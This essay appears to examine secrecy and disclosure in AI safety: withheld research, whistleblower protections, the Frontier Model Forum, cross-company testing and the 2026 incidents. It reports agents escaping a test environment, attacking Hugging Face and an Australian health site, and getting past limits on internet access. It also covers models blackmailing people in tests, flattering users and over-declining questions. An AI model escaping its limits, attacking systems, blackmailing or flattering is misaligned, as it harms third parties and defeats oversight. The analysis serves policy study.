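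There is some evidence that being frank about problems brings bad publicity. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or reported users to the authorities in contrived tests. One commenter was sad to see the press vilify Claude when, in the commenter's view, only Anthropic published such research openly. Another replied that Anthropic had seemed to present reporting users as a desirable feature, but a third quoted Anthropic's own document, which called such behaviour concerning. Executives at other companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer to test their models for blackmail without publishing the results.

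Most unpublished safety work probably has an innocent explanation. Good papers take a long time to write, and staff at a company about to release a model have more urgent things to do. Much safety work is engineering that adapts published methods, and nobody thinks it original enough for a paper. Some of it would be dangerous to publish, such as instructions for bypassing the safeguards on a model in public use. A company may also delay publishing an alarming preliminary result until staff have checked it, because false alarms make people less likely to believe later ones. More speculatively, researchers worry that future models will learn to misbehave from papers that describe AI misbehaving.

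These explanations call for different remedies. A company could mostly solve the problems of time and low novelty by letting staff post short, rough notes. If research is really dangerous, the remedy is to share it only with a limited group. Neither remedy would do much about hoarding, because a company that wants to keep an advantage will not publish a note about it, however easy that is.

### What self-driving-car companies keep to themselves

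Companies that develop self-driving cars face a similar choice about records of crashes and near-crashes. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who worked with such records, each from a different organisation. The video interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the responses into themes.

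All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing data, and one thought it absurd that so many cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Yet none reported using other organisations' safety-critical data to design vehicles. They worried more about revealing how their companies worked than about privacy, since companies could blur faces. The data could show what a company counted as dangerous, how it built its machine-learning systems, where those systems failed, and who might be legally liable. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing.

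One interviewee gave an example of how safety knowledge gets into data. His team searched its recordings for people lying on the ground, because that is where a rider will probably be after a serious collision with a bicycle or motorcycle. This helps engineers find the crashes they most need to study among many hours of ordinary driving. The technique would be easy to share and could save lives if another company used it, but working out what to look for takes skill and money. Another interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Several interviewees thought their own company led the field in some part of this work, and they regarded such knowledge as private property even though they agreed that road safety was a public good.

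This is good evidence that people can sincerely value safety and still treat safety knowledge as a competitive asset, but it does not show how often companies withhold something that would have prevented a crash. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal networks, which may have favoured people unusually willing to talk, and all the views came from Western companies. They also relied on what people said and did not watch them work. Most interviewees were engineers and researchers, who may not know why their executives refuse to share.

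Driverless-car companies are also an imperfect comparison for AI companies because they must show that their cars are reasonably safe before putting them on the road, so safety knowledge directly determines who can sell first. AI companies have mostly been able to release models without passing such a test. If governments introduce one, safety research will become more commercially valuable, and companies may withhold more of it unless the same rules require them to share it.

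Sandhaus and colleagues propose separating knowledge essential to safety, which companies would have to share, from competitive design details, which they could keep private. For example, companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a common simulator without revealing how their own cars handle them. AI companies could share a test that exposes a dangerous behaviour while keeping secret how they trained a model to pass it. This would work less well when attackers could learn from the test what to try.

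### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo worries that a company might build AGI and not tell anybody. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first achieve it. He expects them to wait longer with AGI, because they will fear public alarm, faster rivals and government intervention. The secret will also be easier to keep once AI does much of the research, since fewer people will need to know.

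A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably miss something. Some failures are easy to notice and correct, but a highly capable AI with the wrong goals might prevent people from noticing. A single such failure could be catastrophic if the AI already had wide permissions. If the AI did obey its owners, the same small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

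He once thought that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity, because it would intensify competition and the least careful developer might win. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects China to find out through spying, and points out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from the US Congress.

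Kokotajlo wants the leaders of AI companies to promise not to train AGI in secret, and he wants rules that would make the promise hard to break. He doesn't want companies to publish their models or code, but once a company's models reached a certain score, it would have to publish how its best internal systems performed. It would also have to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally. Finally, it would have to publish its argument that it was not endangering the public, and let employees criticise this argument without asking permission. He estimates that these rules would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for dangers.

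Readers who replied to him doubted that all the important rivals would already know. American companies are probably worse at spying on one another than the Soviet Union was at spying on the Manhattan Project. Performance figures could show rivals which research directions were working and help them raise money, and outside access could let them train their own models on the answers of a leading company's model. One reader thought the companies that guard their secrets best may be the ones that spend most on safety. A transparency rule would then harm the careful companies most and might help the least careful one catch up.

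Another reader answered that a rule binding everyone should not be judged by how much it would hurt one company to disclose alone. The important question under such a rule is whether companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind. This reader also thought that people in the industry and its investors basically already know what is happening, while the public can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. If so, governments and voters would learn much more from disclosure than competitors would.

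Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for disclosing the safety case and the performance figures. A rival can do little with an argument that a model is safe, and the figures reveal a company's pace but not its methods. Access to the models is riskier because researchers could use them for ordinary capabilities work or copy their abilities, but outsiders would need that access to find a hidden fault. His premise that everyone is already racing as fast as possible is also doubtful, because a company that thinks it has a comfortable lead may still be able to go faster. A government could start with the first two disclosures and widen access to the models as monitoring improves.

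### What an audit could find out

When a company withholds a finding that is dangerous, commercially valuable and embarrassing, even the executive who made the decision may believe that danger was the only reason. Outsiders usually don't know the finding exists.

Outsiders could learn more from what a company does after withholding a result, although they mostly can't see this. If the company is worried about public danger, it should be willing to show the result in confidence to someone trustworthy, and reluctant to use it to make its own models more capable. It should also publish findings that are embarrassing but harmless. A company that calls a method too dangerous to share and then builds it into its next product may be telling the truth, but it also has a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

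"On closed-door AI safety research" suggests audits by outsiders, who would sign confidentiality agreements, see all of a company's safety research, and certify whether it was sharing enough. The auditors would need a list of finished results, with the reason for withholding each one and a date for reconsidering it. They could then check whether the reasons matched the results.

Checking a random sample would not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has withheld 200 results and auditors read 30 of them. If the company withheld 20 of the 200 for commercial reasons, the auditors have a 97% chance of reading at least one of those. If it withheld only two for commercial reasons, the chance is 28%, and those two could matter more than all the others. Auditors should also ask researchers privately which unpublished result other companies most need.

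The auditors would still have to judge whether a result is really dangerous, and the people who understand it best usually work for the company. If the audit covered only safety research, a company could evade it by labelling safety work as capabilities research, so the auditors would need to see at least the titles and summaries of its other research. A law that required companies to publish safety research could be evaded in the same way, and it might lead some of them to do less of that research.

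## Employees and independent researchers with confidential knowledge

Employees often know what their company is withholding, but they have usually promised to keep its secrets. Independent researchers are freer to speak, but they may know too little to do useful work, and if they find something dangerous, they may have nobody safe to show it to. People in both groups have to make alone the kind of decision for which MIRI and Conjecture wrote policies, and they can lose their job, savings or reputation if they choose wrongly.

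### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI wanted departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. According to the Vox passage quoted by Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. At OpenAI, this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

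Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement to stay silent when he left OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had also refused, turning down close to $1 million. His case was different because he left shortly before any of his equity would have vested. A departing employee who turns down new money for silence is no worse off than before, but OpenAI was threatening to take back equity that people like Kokotajlo had already earned. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called that threat "egregious and unusual".

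In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the threat should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. One was a letter telling departing employees to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The passage that Hasnain reproduces says the letter was signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Gizmodo reports that Altman had also signed documents of this kind. He could therefore have known about the threat, but his signature doesn't prove that he did, because people sign documents they have not read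 closely.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a promise not to criticise the company. It also released most of them from that promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Fear of an information hazard could not have justified that promise, because the promise forbade even opinions based on published facts. It also made silence misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 50% chance of having a serious safety problem. If it has one, each departing employee has a 60% chance of saying so when free to speak, but only a 10% chance after signing the agreement. If it has none, nobody complains. When five employees leave without signing and say nothing, the probability of a serious problem falls to 1%. If all five signed, it falls only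 to 37%. Outsiders who didn't know about the agreement, which the signatories could not mention, would have been much too reassured by the silence.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo wrote publicly about his refusal. According to the whistleblowing initiative AIWI, this started the conversations that led to the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

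The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because these concentrate on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
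2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

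The signatories accepted that employees should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the allowance for trade secrets does not cover all confidential information. He defines a trade secret as knowledge of how a system works that would help another organisation copy it and reduce the company's competitive advantage. He defines confidential information as anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no advantage. An employee could therefore reveal that managers had overruled a safety team without revealing how to train the model.

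This distinction works well for a failed safeguard or a broken promise, but less well for news of a company's progress. Knowing that a model can do most of its developers' work would not help anyone copy the model, so this information is probably not a trade secret by Saunders's definition, but it might lead a rival to speed up. In other cases the risk cannot be separated from the method, for example if a new training technique makes a model deceptive.

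The fourth principle also leaves a difficult judgement to individuals, so the unilateralist's curse applies. If 1,000 employees know something that would be dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of mistakenly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The anonymous process would reduce this risk by letting someone else review the information first, so companies have good reason to set one up even if they distrust whistleblowers.

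The OpenAI whistleblowers mostly made general charges in public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo telling the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. A charge this general reveals no secrets, but outsiders can't check it.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The company dismissed him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that he was one of two researchers OpenAI had fired for allegedly leaking information.

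In the interview with Patel, published the same week as the "Right to Warn" letter, he said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about the safety and security measures that AGI would require. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had not thought this was sensitive, because the company had already announced a four-year plan for his team's work. He also said that colleagues shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time.

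He believes a memo was a bigger reason for his dismissal. In it, he had argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or methods. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him he would have received another warning and kept his job if not for the memo.

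OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. The article also reports that a hacker read internal discussions of OpenAI's technology in early 2023. Executives told the staff that April but did not inform the public or the police, because the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to have no link to a foreign government. The breach gave his worry about security some basis, whatever the reason for his dismissal.

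Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about whether it contained anything confidential and whether the memo influenced the decision. The only public evidence of what OpenAI told him is his own recollection. He admits that he could have been more diplomatic and that he did not at first remember who had received the document.

A company's planning date for AGI is strategic information, but rivals who had read OpenAI's four-year plan would have learned little from the date in Leopold Aschenbrenner's document. His memo to the board was not a leak, since directors are supposed to oversee the company. Sharing the document was close to what Hobbhahn and Chan recommend for interpretability research, which is to show sensitive ideas to a few trusted people. If OpenAI tolerated this practice without writing down its limits, employees could not know when it would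 get them fired. With an access list like Conjecture's, Aschenbrenner would have known in advance whether he could send the document.

### What the law protects

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI company employees who report dangers, even when the danger involves nothing illegal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that the protection is narrow in three ways.

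The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. An engineer who works on making models faster and discovers a danger is probably not covered. Other California law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a model can pose a serious danger without the developer violating SB 53.

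Covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Harm from separate incidents cannot be combined to reach these thresholds. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

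Employees covered by California's new AI law can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) describes the act as protecting employees who warn the public, but the act's list of recipients does not include the public, journalists or outside researchers. Luskin has a stronger case when she objects that the act does not protect contractors, consultants or outside auditors, and does not specify whether an employee who wins a claim can recover lost pay.

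The short list of recipients helps limit information hazards, because an employee can give officials the dangerous details without giving them to attackers or rivals. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security before passing a report on. However, the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether officials acted on a warning. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which partly meets the second demand of the "Right to Warn" letter.

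The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation, and that colleagues who want to speak will notice. SB 53's rule would help in such a dispute, but concerns about child safety would rarely meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

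The act would also have done little for the people whose cases prompted discussion of it. It might have protected Aschenbrenner for his memo to the board, if his job qualified and he reasonably believed that the danger was catastrophic. It would not have protected him for the document he sent to outside researchers, or Kokotajlo for his warnings to the public.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress with bipartisan support in May 2025, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting a security weakness, a breach of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Luskin notes that it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and that it would override agreements forcing employees into private arbitration,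 which SB 53 leaves in place. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Another federal proposal could weaken existing protection. For three years, it would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the two representatives who drafted it, says that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It isn't clear whether this would include SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are part of California's Labor Code. If it did, and Grassley's bill had not passed, employees of AI companies could lose their current protection before they gained a replacement.

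### A private circle for independent researchers

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger or a violation, but they don't help someone with a useful safety finding that isn't safe to publish. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (September 2022), the pseudonymous independent researcher porby described three imaginary people with this problem. One discovers a trick that makes a model much safer but also makes training much faster, and has no trusted contacts to tell. Another wants to study a public but obscure method and can't ask whether anyone has already done so without drawing attention to it. The third works at a large company that has found something useful for alignment. The company won't pursue the finding because it doesn't improve capabilities, and won't release it because it might reveal future products.

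The proposed remedy was a central hub. Anybody could submit a question, paper or code, but readers would need approval and would sign confidentiality contracts, and only a handful could see the most sensitive material. Some readers would also answer questions from people without access. For example, they could tell a researcher that a project would duplicate existing work without revealing whose work it was.

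The hub never got going. When porby asked people in the field about it, a typical response was that it might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. Nobody was enthusiastic about the work of connecting people with different levels of access. Paying knowledgeable and trusted people to do it would take them away from research.

One commenter thought the field as a whole had a coordination problem, so it was a mistake to ask whether the hub solved any individual's problem. The commenter feared that independent researchers were falling behind as companies stopped publishing. For instance, an interpretability researcher who can study only older public models may explain a mechanism that newer ones no longer use. The commenter instead proposed a single private space, like a laboratory's internal chat and shared documents, which outsiders could join without becoming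 employees. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests a similar central organisation, open internally but closed to outsiders, and criticises MIRI for not living up to its potential in that role. If Taylor's recollections are right, MIRI was not very open internally.

According to porby, researchers already share private documents informally with people they know, but this is hard to do safely on a larger scale. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the same few people who run the models at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic meet at the same parties, and that some of his friends had known many of them since their early twenties or before. Ideas can therefore reach a rival company's staff more easily than they reach a careful independent researcher who lives elsewhere. This is nearly the opposite of what is needed to keep dangerous insights away from people who would use them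 to build AGI.

People without such contacts may abandon their work. A newcomer who replied to porby wanted feedback to avoid useless directions, but didn't know whom to trust with potentially harmful ideas. The advice was to ask in public if the work was safe, get to know people, or choose another topic. porby had dropped several lines of research for this reason.

Whether a formal circle would leak less than these friendships depends mostly on how many people read each finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reader independently has a 98% chance of keeping a secret:

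| Arrangement | People who read the finding | Chance that nobody leaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hub with a few assigned readers | 3 | 94% |
| Five friends, each of whom tells two more | 15 | 74% |
| Shared space where everybody reads everything | 100 | 13% |

The shared space is the cheapest to run and would help outsiders most, but it suits only mildly sensitive material, such as failed experiments. A dangerous finding would be safer with the hub than with friends, although submitting it adds a small risk if the researcher would otherwise have told nobody. The hub might also encourage more research that touches on capabilities. porby thought this risk was low, because the people it would encourage are those who already worry most about publishing.

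Either arrangement could entrench insiders. The obvious ways to vet applicants are references from members and a record of good published work. References favour people who already have friends in the field. A published record is hardest to build for those who have held back their best results because they were dangerous, the people the circle is meant to help. Members would also gain an advantage in jobs and grants, and could dismiss an outsider's idea using evidence the outsider was not allowed to see. Letting anybody submit work and get an answer, as porby proposed, would reduce this problem without adding readers. It would also help newcomers earn trust, because the readers would come to know their unpublished work.

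Neither arrangement would do much about outdated knowledge unless frontier companies took part, and porby expected people in large organisations to share only what they would also publish openly. Employees would have good reason to hesitate, since their employers could treat a submission as a leak. A circle of only independent researchers could help its members avoid duplicating work, but they would still be guessing about the models that matter most.

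## What rival AI companies tell one another and the public

Independent researchers never got their private circle, but the largest AI companies have had something similar since 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit. Amazon and Meta joined later. The members compete for customers, staff and investors, and much of what each one knows would be valuable to the other five. The information they have agreed to share is therefore a fair guide to what rivals will tell one another when they have no legal duty to do so.

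### The Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Threats are attempts by outsiders to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks.

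Competitors have a clear reason to share the first kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new jailbreak works on all six companies' models, and that each company has a 30% chance of finding it in a given month. A company working alone has a 70% chance of still being exposed at the end of the month. If the first to find it tells the rest, the chance that they are all still exposed is the chance that nobody finds it, which is 0.7^6, or about 12%. The finder gives up little, because knowing a way past a safeguard doesn't help anyone train a better model. Publishing the jailbreak would protect the companies equally well but would also tell attackers about it.

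Capabilities are a harder case. A company that warns its rivals that its new model can plan a cyberattack unaided also tells them how well the model handles long, difficult tasks. The agreement tries to address this by restricting how recipients use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. But a research director who has read such a warning can't forget it when deciding what to build next, and nobody outside the director's company could show that it had influenced the decision.

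Little is known about what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the sharing worked. The Forum has since published more, and says it built legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law. But sharing is voluntary, so a member could read everything and contribute almost nothing. The Forum's descriptions also mention no deadline for passing on a warning and no penalty for misusing one.

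All three categories describe dangers, and none clearly covers a new way of making models safer. Even so, the companies evidently do share some defensive methods. The list of permitted uses includes safety research, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that in the first year members exchanged "enhanced safety protocols" as well as vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used what they shared to write guidance on prompts about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. Companies may be less likely to share a better way to train a model to be honest, because the agreement doesn't call for it and a company may well regard it as a commercial advantage.

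The Frontier Model Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at its member companies, but gives no example that an outsider could check. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for deciding how widely to share the results of biological safety tests, and cites information hazards and attention hazards as reasons for it. The Forum also plans to extend the exchange to other frontier companies and to give outsiders some tools it considers too sensitive to publish.

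### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead lists this kind of cross-testing among the ways the companies could cooperate. He argues that a company can have blind spots that a competitor's testers don't share.

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and each relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published their findings in August.

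OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting requests, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to catch a model making things up, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and gave more wrong answers. Anthropic concluded that, overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. It also found that every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

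These findings are more believable than most company statements about safety because each company published results that made its own models look worse on some points. But OpenAI cautioned that it could not compare the models exactly, since each company knew its own systems far better than the other's. Each company also chose its own tests, and could have left out subjects on which its own models did badly. The models were already public, so neither company learned what the other was about to release. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had replaced some of the tested models with GPT-5.

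Here too, the companies told each other about faults in their models but did not share their training methods. A company that learns its model flatters users still has to work out how to stop it, even if its rival already knows how.

### Stopping rivals from copying models

The Forum's members soon used their channel for a more obviously commercial purpose. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". A developer does this by asking another developer's model a huge number of questions, against its terms of service, and training a cheaper model on the answers. The three companies were mainly worried about Chinese competitors.

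There is a safety argument for stopping this copying. A copy can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and the original developer can't correct or withdraw it. Copying also shortens the leader's lead, which in the simplest race model makes the leader take fewer precautions. But the companies would want to stop it even if it carried no risk, because customers can buy the copy for less. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that freely downloadable models were a little more than four months behind the best closed American ones.

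When companies have both commercial and safety reasons for an action, taking it doesn't show which reason was decisive. The exchange of information about copying shows that neither mistrust nor fear of competition law stopped three fierce rivals from cooperating quickly once all of them were losing money. They would give stronger evidence of concern for safety by sharing equally detailed information about a danger that wasn't losing them customers, such as early signs that their own models were deceiving their operators.

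### How the agent incidents of 2026 became public

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The largest incident happened in July, during a test of hacking ability. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code for other developers. The dates below come from OpenAI's own reports, Anadolu Agency, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. "By" marks the latest possible date.

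| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it became public | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent gets past limits on its internet access | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

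In the most serious case, the victim, Hugging Face, announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have disclosed it first. OpenAI published a full report on 26 August, more than five weeks after its discovery, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, released their own reports the same day. That seems a reasonable time for a careful investigation, but other organisations needed to know much sooner that agents might attack them. A short early warning would have served them better than a complete report in August.

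Anthropic announced its breaches before the press reported them, but two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement and at least three months after the first breach. It may have gone back through its records because of what had happened at OpenAI. If so, one company's disclosure led to another's, a benefit of openness that a company weighing its own embarrassment would not count.

It is also hard to call any of the September disclosures wholly voluntary. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had spent weeks investigating how the AI companies had contained their agents and disclosed the incidents before the investigation became known on 30 September. The FTC also planned to demand information from METR, which had reviewed several of the incidents. If evaluators have to hand over what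 they learn in confidence, companies may be less willing to invite them in after the next incident.

Australia had more reason to complain than anyone else, because OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website there, in July according to Tom's Hardware. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Australian government released the recommendations of a review of the incident. It called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The Forum's agreement would not have helped, since it covers warnings between developers, and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government is a member.

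### What the law requires companies to report

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents the act covers involve an injury, a death or a catastrophe that has begun, so an intrusion that physically hurts nobody may not count. In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours.

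These reports go to officials in the jurisdiction that passed the rule. None of these rules would necessarily have led anyone to warn Canberra or tell the public anything.

SB 53 also makes large developers publish frameworks describing in advance how they will manage severe risks, and signatories of the European code must supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider often couldn't tell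 whether a company had kept its word. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

AI companies are likely to face more reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require developers of the largest models to report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena. Australia plans to make frontier companies quickly notify its government of incidents, with significant penalties for those that don't, but it has not yet published draft legislation.

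The Frontier Model Forum wants governments to keep mandatory reporting separate from voluntary sharing. In its May 2026 brief, it argued that companies will tell one another less if doing so can oblige them to report to a regulator. It would require reports only for events that meet a precise definition, and leave near misses to voluntary channels. It also warned that very broad definitions would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and that very short deadlines would produce unreliable ones.

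This is partly right, since engineers who expect to be punished for mentioning near misses will stop mentioning them. But the Forum's members would also benefit from a narrow definition. If it were narrow enough, the companies might hear about an attack like the one on Hugging Face while the government did not. A better solution is to require a brief early notice, accept that it may contain mistakes, and stop officials from using it to punish the company that sent it. The Australian review recommended looking into such protections. Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement did not include limits on how officials could use the reports.

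### What government institutes can tell one another

Governments also hold confidential information about frontier models. The AI safety institutes (AISIs) of Britain and the United States, both since renamed, test some models before release and belong to an international network of similar bodies. Most other members have no leading AI companies to study in their own countries. Thurnherr (2025) asks what the two institutes should share with the other members in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*.

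Her method uses two questions. Does the information include a company's secrets? If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security? If the answer to both is no, the institute should share it by default. If the answer to either is yes, it should keep the information from the network, although it might still tell one trusted ally. In unclear cases, it should decide according to its own country's priorities. Her examples fall into three groups:

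| Thurnherr's category | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No brainers" (share by default) | Lessons about running an institute, standards for testing models and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" (decide each case) | Unfinished research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed testing methods, test results once the model is on sale |
| "High trust" (withhold from the network) | Test results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

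A test result can become easier to share once the model is released. Before the release, competitors and foreign governments could use the result to learn what is coming. Afterwards, much of that information is no longer secret, because customers can use the model.

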